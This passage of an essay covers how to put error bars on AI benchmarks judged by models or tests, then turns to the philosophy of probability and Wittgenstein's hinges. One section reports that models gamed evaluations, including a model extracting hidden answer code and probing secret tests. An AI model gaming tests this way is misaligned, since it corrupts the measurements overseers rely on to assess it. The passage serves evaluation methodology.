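| Chance between repeats | 28.5 | 1.8 |
| Responses in the same hazard category | 17.9 | 7.2 |
| Response × wording | 4.0 | 2.8 |

(The 44.2% is slightly above 43.9% because it leaves the fixed components out of the total.)

If 3.3 is 1.8% of the total variance, the interaction's variance is about 160 and its standard deviation is nearly 13. One standard deviation then corresponds to odds of several hundred thousand to one, which are too extreme to measure from 120 verdicts per judge on each response. The 87% therefore probably comes mostly from judges that gave the same verdict on a response every time. The interaction is the largest source of variance on both scales, but chance ranks second on the probability scale and fourth on the log-odds scale. The probability scale is the natural choice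 for the error bar on a safe rate, because the rate is an average of passes and fails. Messing warns against applying either percentage to a benchmark with a different safe rate.

### Judges that favour particular systems

Adding questions doesn't average out a judge's preference for one system, so Anand found a ceiling on a single judge's reliability. The ceiling depends on the questions. With the six current judges, it was just under the conventional threshold of 0.8 on MT-Bench but reached 0.83, 0.92 and 0.93 on the other three question sets.

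Improving the instructions was a cheaper way to raise the ceiling than adding judges. Anand compared a general 0-to-5 scale with MT-Bench's instructions, which use a 1-to-10 scale and provide the judge with reference answers for some subjects. With the same systems, questions and judges, the ceiling rose from 0.62 to 0.80, and the number of judges needed to reach 0.8 with 30 questions fell from 18 to three.

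The ceiling rose to 0.986, almost no limit at all, when judges chose the better of two answers instead of scoring each one. That estimate comes from only 11 systems, but even the lower end of its interval is high, at 0.934. However, the judges' agreement concealed a bias toward the answer shown first. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first than when it came second. That gap is larger than the median improvement claimed in 53 published comparisons of this type, which was 7.0 points. Adding more judges with the same bias wouldn't remove it, but showing every pair in both orders balances it.

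Repeated verdicts can also make a judge look more consistent than it is if they are stored copies rather than new judgments. In Anand's first attempt, the service that passed requests to the judges stored their replies, and 99.8% of the repeats came back as exact copies.

### Rotating the judges

Using five judges normally means paying for five verdicts on every answer. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of that cost by rotating the judges. The coding testers, who have five runs of each fault, could send the first run to one judge, the second to another, and so on. They would still pay for 1,000 verdicts, but every judge would mark the same share of each model's work. If one judge is two points stricter than the panel's average on one model, the other judges' leniency cancels out that strictness.

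Zhu and colleagues tested this on MT-Bench with five models, which also served as the judges. They allowed five verdicts per question and counted how often the top-ranked model differed from the full panel's choice:

| How the five verdicts were used | Wrong model on top |
|---|---|
| One judge marks five answers | 51% |
| A randomly chosen judge marks each of five answers | 33% |
| Five judges mark one answer | 27% |
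| Five judges take turns over five answers | 20% |

Rotation works better than having all five judges grade one answer because it also averages over five answers, which vary from run to run. On a second benchmark that simulates mental-health support, a single judge ranked the wrong model first 20% of the time, while the methods with several judges never did.

"Wrong" here means different from the panel's average, so a mistake that all five judges share counts as correct. Rotation does protect against one judge's preference for itself. Qwen tied for first by its own verdicts but came last in the panel's ranking.

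The benefit of rotating judges depends on what the coding testers treat as the yardstick. Their original design, with one prompt and one judge, had a standard error of 5.8 points. If the five judges' average defines success, rotation removes the judges' contribution to the variance and lowers the standard error to 4.1. If the five are a sample of all the judges the testers would have accepted, rotation only reduces that contribution to a fifth of its original size, and the standard error is 4.5.

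### What item response theory adds

A judge that gives low scores may be strict, or it may be unable to tell good answers from bad ones. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, separates these possibilities. Exam boards use it to estimate a pupil's ability and a question's difficulty from the same results. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, instead estimate the quality of each answer and the properties of the judge:

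chance of score k or higher = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(q − bₖ)))

Here q is the answer's quality, bₖ is the quality at which the judge has an even chance of giving score k or higher, and a is how sharply that chance rises with quality. A strict judge has high thresholds bₖ, which testers can adjust for. When a is near zero, the judge's scores hardly depend on quality, and no adjustment can fix that.

Choi and colleagues first check whether the estimates survive small changes to the judge's instructions, such as typing errors, extra line breaks and synonyms. They compare the judge with human markers only if the estimates pass this check. This comparison is essential because the method infers quality from the judge's scores. If a judge overrates long answers under every wording, long answers will appear better.

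They also calculate reliability, the share of variation in estimated quality that reflects real differences between answers, and take a value below 0.7 as a sign that a model can't serve as a judge. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, objects that reliability depends partly on the answers. Even a perfect judge gets a low value if the answers are all about equally good, because there are few real differences to detect.

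Zhu demonstrated the problem with a related statistic, KR-20, which measures how consistently a set of yes-or-no marks ranks answers. The judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, marked short science answers against checklists of ten points. Zhu had constructed the answers, so the correct marks were known. KR-20 was 0.522 for the judge's marks and 0.523 for the correct ones, so the low value came from the answers. In simulations that kept the judge's error rate at 4.7% and changed only how much the answers varied, KR-20 went from 0.01 to 0.68.

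Checked against the correct marks, the judge had credited 10.4% of the points that were missing from answers and rejected only 0.1% of those that were present. Almost all its mistakes were too lenient, so marking more answers would not have cancelled them out.

Expert marks can also help testers choose a grader. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, compared five ways of setting up AI graders on essays, two sets of biology tasks and attempts to elicit harmful answers. Giving the model a single rubric worked best, reducing the average error by 9 to 25 percentage points of the scoring range compared with the baseline graders. More elaborate methods often did worse. In several cases, the single-rubric grader matched non-expert human graders at less than a thousandth of the cost. Dev and colleagues still urge benchmark developers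 to check their graders against subject experts before using them.

### Test suites that fail correct work

Automatic tests usually give the same verdict each time, so repeated runs don't reveal a faulty test's errors, and the error bar doesn't include them. This consistency also makes automatic tests look more objective than judges.

Buchanan and colleagues found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Some came from changed software or tight resource limits, but Terminal-Bench (2026) reports that other tasks had instructions that didn't match the tests. One task asked for a database query in PostgreSQL, but its tests required output from another system, Spark SQL. An agent that followed the instructions would fail every time, and grading it with five copies of the same test suite would give the same result.

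After the repairs, agents' scores rose by up to 12 points, and every task had been solved by at least one agent. The ranking of 19 agents hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.958 between the old and new orders. So the defects distorted estimates of how many tasks an agent can solve more than they distorted the broad ranking. But close comparisons may still be unreliable, since a few neighbouring agents can swap places without lowering the correlation much.

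### Test suites that pass cheating

Tests can also pass solutions that rely on reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the task or the grader. OpenAI reports that METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at roughly 13 hours. After human reviewers removed the successes that came from reward hacking, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to find suspicious runs, and several people then decide how to score them. Human judgement is therefore part of a grader that looks fully automatic.

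The decision mattered even more for GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR (2026) caught cheating more often than any public model it had tested in the same type of harness. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it hid code in its trial submissions to learn about the secret tests. Its estimated 50% time horizon depended on how METR treated such runs:

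| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | – |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. The interval from 5 to 40 hours treats the scoring rule as fixed. Counting cheating as failure is the right rule for measuring how often the model solves tasks legitimately, but it may understate what the model could do without cheating, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Discarding the runs with cheating avoids assuming that the model would have failed, but leaves no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about the horizon.

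Cheating also undermines the correction formula. A model that cheats more gets more of its failures past the tests, so a false-pass rate estimated from a model that cheats less would be too low for it.

### When the grader can stay fixed

Testers can hold a grader fixed if it defines success. When a contract requires software to pass a specific test suite, the pass rate on that suite is what testers want to measure, and it doesn't matter that another suite would give a different rate. They can then claim only that the agent passes these tests, not that it repairs the faults.

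Testers can also hold the grader fixed if they have measured its errors on every model they compare, corrected the scores for those errors, and included the uncertainty from the human labels. If neither justification applies, testers making a claim about right answers should use several graders, treat them as random, and say that the graders may share a bias that hasn't been measured.

In doubtful cases, such as a judge that rates the quality of code, a blind marking study would settle most of the argument. At least two experts would mark a random sample of each model's answers without knowing which model wrote them or what the judge decided. If the experts agree with each other and the judge's error rates are similar across models, one correction is enough. If the rates differ, each model needs its own labels. If the experts disagree with each other as often as the judges do, the definition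 of success is too vague, so the testers need to rewrite the marking standard before collecting more scores.

Such a study has to be fairly large. To detect a difference between false-pass rates of 10% and 20% four times out of five, testers need about 200 independent wrong answers from each model. If a model is right 70% of the time, the experts would have to mark about 650 of its answers to find that many. Checking a test suite usually takes less work. Testers can run it on solutions they know are right, including unusual ones, and on solutions they have deliberately broken. They can then read a sample of the agents' passing attempts for signs of cheating.

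## Whether anything can be probable unless something is certain

Calculating an error bar always requires taking something as given. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether every probability depends on something given, and whether what is given has to be certain. The American philosopher Clarence Irving Lewis thought that a probability must rest on a certainty, while the German philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach thought that it could rest on other probabilities without end. They argued about it from 1930 to 1952 without either persuading the other.

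### Lewis's shrinking product

Lewis held that our knowledge of the world is only ever probable, and that a probability is always relative to some ground. "Rain is 90% likely" is short for "rain is 90% likely, given that the barometer is falling". If it is only probable that the barometer is falling, that probability needs its own ground, such as the barometer working properly, and so on. In his 1929 book *Mind and the World-Order*, Lewis argued that this chain has to end in something certain. He repeated the point in 1946: "If anything is to be probable, then something must be certain."

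Lewis's main argument was arithmetical. Suppose each statement in the chain has a probability of 0.9 given the next one. Lewis multiplied these probabilities, which gives 0.81 for two links, 0.35 for ten and 0.005 for fifty. An endless chain would therefore reduce every probability to zero. Since some things plainly are probable, he concluded that the chain must end in something certain.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Clarence Irving Lewis* (2007), Lewis thought a person could be certain only of what their senses present at this moment and what they now seem to remember, so facts about barometers could not be certain. Someone looking at a table could be wrong that a table is there, but not about how things look. He also allowed beliefs to raise one another's probability, provided each already had some support from experience.

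### Reichenbach's objection

Reichenbach described knowledge as "an elastic net of probability relations, floating in open space". He considered the demand for certainty a remnant of rationalism, in which probable knowledge was acceptable only within a framework of certain knowledge. Lewis replied that probabilities can't support one another if none of them has support independent of the others.

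Reichenbach also had a mathematical objection, which was that Lewis had done only half of the calculation. It sometimes rains when the barometer is steady, so the chance of rain has two parts:

P(rain) = P(rain given falling) × P(falling) + P(rain given not falling) × P(not falling)

This is the rule of total probability, and Lewis's product is only its first term. Reichenbach presents the rule as a pattern of inference in *Philosophical Foundations of Probability*. If a statement has probability p, and a second statement has probability u when the first is true and v when it is false, then the second has probability pu + (1 − p)v. When p is 1, the v term drops out, so reasoning from a certain premise is a special case of reasoning from a probable one.

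Bertrand Russell independently made the same mistake as Lewis in a book of 1948. Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2017), in *Fading Foundations*, trace what happened next. Reichenbach pointed out the error in a letter of March 1949, and Russell conceded it within a month. Lewis was not persuaded when Reichenbach put the correction to him in person at a symposium in December 1951. He answered that even with the second term included, he doubted that an endless chain could settle on any value except zero, and he challenged Reichenbach to prove that it could. Reichenbach died in April 1953 without having done so.

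### A chain that settles at two thirds

Atkinson and Peijnenburg supply the missing proof. Their example is a colony of bacteria, in which each bacterium has a single mother. Let A0 be the statement that a particular bacterium has some trait, A1 that its mother had it, A2 that its grandmother had it, and so on back without end. Let a be the probability that a daughter has the trait if her mother had it, and b the probability if her mother lacked it. If a and b are the same in every generation, the rule of total probability gives:

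P(A0) = a × P(A1) + b × (1 − P(A1)) = b + (a − b)P(A1)

Suppose a is 0.9 and b is 0.2. Then P(A0) = 0.2 + 0.7 × P(A1). The mother's probability depends on the grandmother's in the same way, so P(A1) = 0.2 + 0.7 × P(A2). Substituting this into the first equation gives P(A0) = 0.34 + 0.49 × P(A2), and one more generation gives 0.438 + 0.343 × P(A3). After n steps:

P(A0) = b[1 + (a − b) + (a − b)² + … + (a − b)ⁿ⁻¹] + (a − b)ⁿ × P(An)

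The only unknown is P(An), the probability of the last ground. Its weight, (a − b)ⁿ, is 0.7 after one link and 0.028 after ten, and it approaches zero as links are added. The sum in front of it approaches b/(1 − a + b), which is 0.2/0.3, or two thirds.

The table compares Lewis's product with the full rule. It shows P(A0) when the last ancestor certainly had the trait and when she certainly lacked it.

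| Links | Lewis's product, last ancestor had the trait | Full rule, last ancestor had it | Full rule, last ancestor lacked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.810 | 0.830 | 0.340 |
| 5 | 0.590 | 0.723 | 0.555 |
| 10 | 0.349 | 0.676 | 0.648 |
| 20 | 0.122 | 0.667 | 0.666 |

After 20 links, it hardly matters whether the last ancestor had the trait. Atkinson and Peijnenburg call this effect "fading foundations". It arises because the chain gets longer and a and b contribute something at every link. This differs from the familiar way a Bayesian's starting opinion loses influence as evidence accumulates, because no new evidence about this bacterium comes in.

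Lewis's argument leaves out b. His product is correct only if b is zero, which would mean that no daughter could have the trait unless her mother had it. In that case, the probability does fall to zero in an endless chain with a below 1, as he said. The philosopher Dennis Dieks has suggested that Lewis may have had only such cases in mind. Atkinson and Peijnenburg reply that Lewis had plenty of opportunities to say so and never did. They had already argued, in *Probability without certainty* (2005), that Reichenbach's case is the general one, in which a statement has some chance of being true both with and without its ground, so its probability is above zero. This seems right for most ordinary evidence, since few things we believe have only one possible explanation.

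### When the regress goes wrong

In their version of the example, Atkinson and Peijnenburg set a at 0.99 and b at 0.02. The probability again settles at two thirds, but a − b is now 0.97. Because each statement depends more closely on the next, the last ground loses weight more slowly, taking about 117 generations to fall to 0.028.

In the extreme case, a is 1 and b is 0, so each statement is true exactly when the next one is. The formula then reduces to P(A0) = P(A1) = P(A2) and so on, which never determines a value for any of them. The old worry about endless chains of reasons is therefore justified when each reason and the next strictly imply each other.

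The values of a and b can also change along the chain. The weight of the last ground is then the product of all the differences a − b. If each difference lies between 0 and 1, this product shrinks to zero exactly when the shortfalls, 1 − (a − b), add up to infinity. In one of Atkinson and Peijnenburg's examples, the shortfalls are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, which add up to only about 0.64. However long the chain is, its last ground has a weight of at least one half. P(A0) approaches 3/8 plus half the probability of that ground, so it could lie anywhere from 0.375 to 0.875. An endless chain of this kind has no last ground to fix P(A0) within that range.

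A chain may settle on a probability too low to give much reason for belief. With a at 0.3 and b at 0.1, P(A0) is 0.125, so the bacterium probably lacks the trait. Atkinson and Peijnenburg accept that this kind of support is necessary but not sufficient for a justified belief.

*Infinite Epistemic Regress and Internalism* (2014) objects that they don't address the traditional problem of endless reasons, because they don't adopt all three assumptions behind it. This may limit what their result shows about justification in general, but it doesn't save Lewis's argument, which was about what happens to a probability.

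### Reasons that nobody can list

Human beings can't go through an endless list of reasons. Defenders of endless chains may answer that a person can calculate the probability the chain converges on, but Podlaskowski and Smith (2014), in *Probabilistic regresses and the availability problem for infinitism*, argue that being able to calculate a probability isn't the same as having reasons. They imagine Carl, who is brilliant at arithmetic but can't grasp some of the concepts in the reasons he is given. Carl works out the right answer from a list of conditional probabilities, but he isn't justified in believing the conclusion because he doesn't understand what supports it.

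Atkinson and Peijnenburg agree about Carl. They say that justification requires some respect for the rules of probability, but they don't claim that calculation is enough. They also deny that anyone needs to understand the whole chain. With a at 0.9 and b at 0.2, a person who understands the first 13 links can place P(A0) within a range less than one percentage point wide, whatever the later links are. Someone content with a range of 17 points can stop after five links. Justification is then a trade-off between the accuracy a person wants and the number of reasons they can keep in mind.

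Podlaskowski and Smith anticipated this reply. They argue that if nobody needs the distant propositions, those propositions aren't serving as reasons, and the result no longer supports infinitism, the view that endless chains of reasons can justify beliefs. It shows only that a probability can be worked out without a grounding reason. They still call this an important result against foundationalism, the view that justification has to start from beliefs that don't need support from other beliefs.

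Their criticism seems fair as applied to infinitism. But Lewis claimed that a probability needs a ground that is certain, and the person who stops after 13 links has no idea whether the thirteenth ancestor had the trait.

### Jeffrey's rule for uncertain evidence

The bacteria example shows how probabilities can fit together at one moment, but a defender of Lewis could still say that learning requires certainty. In the standard account, conditionalization, someone who learns E changes their credence in A (their degree of belief, written as a probability) to their old credence in A given E. They are then certain of E from that point on.

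The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for evidence that is less than certain. According to Bogen's *Notes to Theory and Observation in Science* (2013), Jeffrey showed how to do what Lewis thought impossible.

Suppose a woman sees someone approaching through fog and wonders whether it is her friend Anna. Let A be "it is Anna" and E be "the coat is red". The woman's credence in A is 0.8 given E and 0.3 given not-E, because Anna usually wears red. Before she gets a good look, her credence in E is 0.4, which makes her credence in A 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6, or 0.5. Then the fog thins for a second. The coat looks reddish, and her credence in E rises to 0.7. Jeffrey's rule gives:

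new credence in A = 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.65

If she had become certain that the coat was red, the rule would have given 0.8, the same answer as conditionalization. With more than two possible colours, the rule multiplies the credence in A given each colour by the new credence in that colour, and adds the results.

Lewis could reply that the woman did learn for certain how the coat looked to her, and that she should conditionalize on that. Jeffrey answered that people often can't put into words what an experience taught them. Any sentence they could be certain of, such as "it looked reddish", leaves out too much of what changed their minds. This answer is persuasive for a glimpse in fog. It means that a practical rule for learning shouldn't depend on finding a sentence that captures what the experience taught, though it doesn't prove that no such sentence could exist.

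Jeffrey's wider position, radical probabilism, treats judgements of probability as basic, not as resting on certainties. *Probability all the Way Up* adds that someone who starts out uncertain will stay uncertain unless the data logically exclude every alternative. The fog example is consistent with this, since Jeffrey's rule keeps the woman's credence in A between 0.3 and 0.8, whatever her credence in E becomes.

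One challenge to radical probabilism is that it treats probabilities as subjective but still regards some probability judgements as better than others. Another is that a decision theory built on subjective probabilities can't tell anyone what they ought to do. *Radical Probabilism Revisited* (2022) argues that Jeffrey's view can meet both challenges.

### The links that stay fixed

Jeffrey's rule uses the woman's old conditional credences, 0.8 and 0.3, together with her new credence in E. This is legitimate only if the glimpse left them unchanged, a condition called rigidity. Suppose Anna is short and the glimpse also showed that the figure was very tall. The woman's credence in A might then fall to 0.3 given a red coat and 0.1 given any other. Her new credence in A should be 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.24, but Jeffrey's rule, applied to the colour alone, would give 0.65.

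Jeffrey knew this, and *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning* notes that he denied that rigidity always holds. One remedy is to divide the possibilities more finely, by height as well as colour, but the woman then has to keep her credence in A given each combination fixed. Another is to let the conditional credences change, and *The kinematics of belief and desire* extends Jeffrey's method in this way. Even so, we need a further assumption about what stays the same, because new values for a few probabilities don't determine all the others.

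A similar objection applies to the bacteria example. *A Note Concerning Infinite Regresses of Deferred Justification* argues that the answer of two thirds follows by ordinary deduction from the values of a and b, so the endless chain of ancestors does not help justify it. A foundationalist can accept the answer, as long as the values of a and b rest on basic beliefs.

Atkinson and Peijnenburg reply that conditional probabilities are unlike traditional basic beliefs. They say what to expect if something else is true, not that anything is true. They come from observation, for example from counting how many daughters of affected mothers have the trait. Anyone can also question them and ask for further support. To support the value of P(A0 given A1), a biologist might bring in a further fact B, such as the temperature of the dish:

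P(A0 given A1) = P(A0 given A1 and B) × P(B given A1) + P(A0 given A1 and not-B) × P(not-B given A1)

Atkinson and Peijnenburg show that networks built this way can also converge to definite values. But the biologist who questioned one conditional probability now needs three others: the two conditional probabilities for A0, and the probability of B given A1. Any of these can be questioned in turn, but every calculation still takes some conditional probabilities as given.

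The values of a and b also affect P(A0) far more than the distant ancestors do. If a is 0.9 and b is 0.2, knowing nothing about the tenth ancestor leaves P(A0) uncertain by less than three percentage points. But if the biologist knows only that a lies between 0.85 and 0.95, and b between 0.15 and 0.25, then P(A0) in a long chain could be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.83. Adding more links wouldn't narrow that range, because the same error affects every link.

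Using the rules of probability is also a commitment. Some critics reworked the problem with belief functions, which let a person withhold belief from both a statement and its denial. In one example, a four-sided die controlled a lamp, and one side gave no information about whether the lamp was on. The critics' method gave a degree of belief of 1/2 that the lamp was on, whereas they said ordinary probability would give 3/7. Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2020), in *Probability functions, belief functions and infinite regresses*, reply that the two figures describe different situations, and that both methods give 1/2 when applied to the same one. They get this result by counting only what the person can be sure of and giving the unknown cases a probability of zero, so the agreement between the methods depends on a choice about how to represent ignorance.

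Reichenbach and Jeffrey have the better case. Neither a chain of grounds nor a piece of evidence has to end in a statement with probability 1. Lewis was right that a probability can't be worked out from nothing, but a person can take something as given without being certain of it. For example, the biologist can use a = 0.9 today and change it next week after counting more bacteria. In statistics, many of the conditional probabilities come from a model that an analyst has chosen and can test. Some philosophers think other commitments, which they call hinges, have to be in place before anyone can test anything.

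## Propositions that inquiry takes for granted

A biologist counting bacteria takes for granted that the dish is real and that cells don't vanish when nobody is looking. Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote about commitments like these in the last eighteen months of his life, in notes that his editors published in 1969 as *On Certainty*.

Wittgenstein was responding to two papers by the philosopher G. E. Moore. Moore had claimed to prove that an external world exists by holding up one hand and then the other. He also listed things he claimed to know with certainty, such as that the earth had existed for many years before his birth. Wittgenstein agreed that nobody seriously doubts these things but denied that Moore knew them. He thought that someone who knows something can give grounds for it, and that any evidence Moore gave for having hands would be no more certain than the fact that he had them.

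### The river and its bed

In sections 341 to 343, Wittgenstein says that our questions and doubts depend on exempting some propositions from doubt. He compares these propositions to hinges: "If I want the door to turn, the hinges must stay put." He says that leaving some things undoubted is part of the logic of investigation, not something we settle for because we lack the time to investigate everything. In section 105, he adds that people confirm or reject a hypothesis only within a system, which is more the medium they argue in than the starting point of their arguments.

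The exemption need not be permanent. Sections 96 to 98 compare some propositions to a hardened river channel and others to the water flowing through it. Over time, hard propositions can become fluid and fluid ones can harden. People may therefore test a proposition at one time and use it as "a rule of testing" at another.

Wright (2004) compares "I have two hands" with arithmetic in *Hinge Propositions and the Serenity Prayer*. Normally, someone who looked down and saw no hands would distrust their eyes, so "I have two hands" works as a rule for judging eyesight. But a patient waking up after surgery on a badly damaged hand can look to find out whether the hand is still there. Arithmetic almost never changes roles in this way. If someone counts 13 satsumas and 7 bananas in a bowl and then counts 21 pieces of fruit altogether, they conclude that they miscounted or that someone added a piece,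 not that 13 + 7 is sometimes 21.

### Wright's right to trust

Wright sorts Wittgenstein's examples into three kinds. People protect some propositions, such as simple sums and "I have two hands", from contrary evidence. Others, such as what a person's own name is, have so much evidence behind them that giving them up would cast doubt on every ordinary way of finding things out. The third kind, which Wright calls Proper Hinges, includes "the earth exists" and "physical objects continue to exist when nobody perceives them". No experience seems to count for or against these, because they determine what experience is evidence of.

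Wright thinks it isn't enough to say that hinges are rules and that rules can't be false. Inquiry aims to find out what is true, so a rule of evidence can be bad if it leads people away from the truth.

Wright's own answer starts with someone who counts the books on a shelf and gets 26. The result depends on their memory working and on no book popping in or out of existence during the count. They could check these things, but each check would take further things of the same sort for granted, without end. Wright argues that careful inquiry can't require people to check everything, since nobody can. A person is entitled to trust a presupposition when nothing counts against it and trying to justify it would start such a regress.

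This argument fits memory and eyesight better than it fits Proper Hinges, because nobody knows how to begin justifying "there is a material world", so no regress starts. Wright suggests extending the idea, because anyone who decides what to do relies on beliefs about the past and about laws of nature, which go beyond what they can observe directly. But he admits that the extension is unfinished and might permit too much, such as belief in God. He also says that being entitled to trust something is not directly connected to how likely it is to be true.

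### Certainty without reasons

Other readers think "trust" is the wrong word. Moyal-Sharrock (2016), in *The Animal in Epistemology*, objects that Wright's trust is reasonable only in a practical sense, because it keeps people from being paralysed, and that Wittgenstein explicitly rejects this sort of explanation in section 343. On her reading, a hinge is a way of acting. People reach for a towel without wondering whether it exists, and Wittgenstein described this certainty as "something animal". A cloakroom attendant takes a token and looks at its number. If the customer announced "this is a token", the attendant would be baffled, because the exchange already depends on its being one.

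Moyal-Sharrock concludes that hinges aren't propositions. The same sentence can express an ordinary claim in other circumstances, and she then calls it the hinge's "doppelgänger". If hinges are neither true nor false, they can't have probabilities, and the demand for reasons ends in action, with no further belief that needs support.

Duncan Pritchard agrees that reasons neither produce nor remove our hinge commitments, but holds that their content is still propositional. According to Moyal-Sharrock, he points out that people can draw conclusions about hinges. Someone who knows that Napoleon won the battle of Austerlitz in 1805 can apparently infer that the universe is more than five minutes old, and it is hard to see how anyone could infer that conclusion if it were not a proposition. Pritchard suggests that people's attitude towards it isn't the kind of belief that could amount to knowledge.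 Moyal-Sharrock replies that nobody really makes this inference, because anyone who dates the battle is already relying on a universe with a past. That may describe how historians think, but it doesn't explain why the inference looks valid when written down.

### Whether Wittgenstein held the theory

*On Certainty* is a first draft, and Wittgenstein didn't choose all of its contents. According to *Wittgenstein on Hinges* (Maddy, 2019), which draws on Brian Rogers's study of the manuscripts, most of the material on propositions that stand fast is in sections 66 to 299. The editors selected these sections from several notebooks. Wittgenstein wrote them during cancer treatment and was unhappy with them. He was more satisfied with the sections from 300 on, which he wrote in the final weeks of his life.

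Maddy proposes that the theory of hinges is one position in a debate that Wittgenstein would eventually have rejected. Moore insists that he has hands. The sceptic replies that this doesn't rule out a deceiving demon. The hinge theorist accepts that Moore has no evidence and looks for another way to defend him. On Maddy's reading, the sceptic has misled both Moore and the hinge theorist into thinking that ordinary evidence isn't good enough. A person who can see, feel and move a hand has excellent evidence that it's there. In section 503, Wittgenstein imagines calling something a tree, then finding on a closer look that it isn't one. He asks what good it would do to insist that he knows if everyone else and all the other evidence were against him.

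Maddy presents this as one illuminating reading among several, and the reading requires guessing how Wittgenstein would have revised his notes. The image of the hinges comes from the last part of the notes, so Wittgenstein hadn't dropped the idea by then. Schroeder (2024), in *Farewell to Hinge Propositions*, finds passages supporting both sides of each main dispute about hinges. He regards Moore's truisms as ordinary claims about the world that could turn out false. He argues that the fundamental things are the standards of rationality that lead people to treat such claims as certain.

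### Necessity and Enabling

The disagreement becomes more precise when hinges have to fit into a system of probabilities. Vassend (2023), in *What hinge epistemology and Bayesian epistemology can learn from each other*, defines two properties that a hinge H should have in relation to some ordinary claim B:

- **Necessity Property:** p(B given not-H) = 0, and a rational person can't judge how probable B is without first judging how probable it is given H.
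- **Enabling Property:** there is some evidence E that a person could learn for which p(B given H and E) differs from p(B given H).

Suppose B is "my friend is walking towards me" and H is "there is an external world of physical objects". H is necessary for B, because a friend can't walk towards me if there are no physical objects. If H is true, seeming to see the friend makes B more probable, so H also appears to enable inquiry into B.

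A hinge is also supposed to be beyond doubt. In Bayesian terms, a reason to doubt a hinge H has to lower its probability, so Vassend takes "beyond doubt" to mean that nothing people can investigate empirically would make H less probable.

### Four claims that clash

Vassend shows that the following claims can't all be true:

1. Hinges have probabilities.
2. Those probabilities are below one.
3. Hinges have the Necessity Property.
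4. Nothing that people can find out by empirical investigation lowers the probability of a hinge.

Let Q be an ordinary claim that depends on H. Suppose p(H) = 0.9, p(Q given H) = 0.5 and p(Q given not-H) = 0. The probability of Q is then 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45. Since Q can be true only if H is, learning Q would raise H to 1. Learning that Q is false has the opposite effect:

p(H given not-Q) = p(H) × p(not-Q given H) / p(not-Q) = 0.9 × 0.5 / 0.55 ≈ 0.82

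Learning that Q is false eliminates half of the probability on H and none of the probability on not-H, so H becomes less probable. This happens whenever p(H) is below one and Q has some chance of being true. Learning that the friend is not coming would therefore make the existence of the external world less probable.

That result is odd, and a hinge epistemologist could object that nobody learns not-Q by itself. A person learns it by looking down the road and finding it empty, and an empty road presupposes physical objects as much as a friend does. Vassend also says that whatever follows from not-H can't be a legitimate reason to doubt H. Since not-Q follows from not-H, this restriction, applied strictly, would exclude the case that produces the clash.

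The four claims are compatible if the fourth covers only how things seem to people and every experience is equally likely with and without an external world. No experience would then change the probability of H from 0.9. But the probability of Q could never rise above 0.9 either, however clearly the person seemed to see the friend. So a hinge epistemologist who wants people to be nearly certain of everyday facts needs to give up one of the claims as Vassend states them.

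### Can a contingent claim have probability one?

The second claim is the easiest to question. Vassend defends it with the regularity principle, which holds that nobody should give a probability of zero or one to a contingent proposition (one that could have been true or false). Neither conditionalization nor Jeffrey's rule can change a probability of one. One of Vassend's examples of a hinge is that no one has ever been to the moon. Someone who gave this a probability of one in 1950 would have conditionalized on the news reports of 1969 without becoming any less certain.

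As it stands, the principle conflicts with conditionalization, which gives a probability of one to whatever a person learns. Vassend therefore proposes "moderate regularity", which applies only to contingent propositions that a person hasn't yet conditionalized on. This version still applies to hinges, because they are supposed to be in place before any conditionalizing starts.

Even the moderate version has exceptions. Vassend describes people as having a probability distribution over all possible ages of the earth. If that distribution is a smooth curve, each exact age has probability zero, and only ranges of ages have positive probability. "The earth is not exactly 4.5 billion years old" then has probability one, although it is contingent and nobody has learned it.

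The argument from learning also has a gap, because it assumes that the new evidence had a nonzero probability beforehand. Vassend thinks conditional probabilities can exist even when it didn't. For example, someone certain that a coin lands heads 60% of the time gives zero probability to a bias of 70%, but can still say that heads would have a probability of 0.7 if the bias were 70%. In the same way, a person could be certain of H and still have a credence in H given some evidence they had thought impossible. If that evidence arrived, they could drop H. But this helps only when the person had thought the evidence impossible. The news reports of 1969 weren't impossible, since someone might have faked them, so no number of such reports would have lowered a probability of one.

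Vassend's other argument is about betting. On a common view, a person with a credence of one in H should be willing to risk any sum to win a dollar if H is true. Vassend wouldn't take that bet on the existence of the external world. But the bet is a poor test, because if there were no external world there would be no money to lose. The argument also fits badly with Vassend's conclusion that hinges have no probabilities, which implies that people have no betting dispositions towards them.

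So regularity has exceptions, but its motive is sound for any claim that evidence could overturn. That motive has much less force for Wright's Proper Hinges. If no experience could count against the existence of a material world, someone can give it a probability of one without losing the chance to discover a mistake.

### Leaving hinges out

Moretti and Wright arrived at similar options from a different problem, which Wright calls leaching. If people accept hinges without evidence, that lack of support may spread to everything they base on those hinges. Wright's earlier reply was that a person could still know there was a hand in front of them but would lack evidence that they knew it.

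Moretti and Wright (2022), in *Epistemic entitlement, epistemic risk and leaching*, accept that a theorem by Roger White makes the problem harder. Let P be "there is a hand in front of me", let E be the experience of seeming to see one, and let S be the hypothesis that a demon is producing this experience in a world without physical objects. If S has some probability and E wasn't certain in advance, then:

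p(P given E) < p(not-S)

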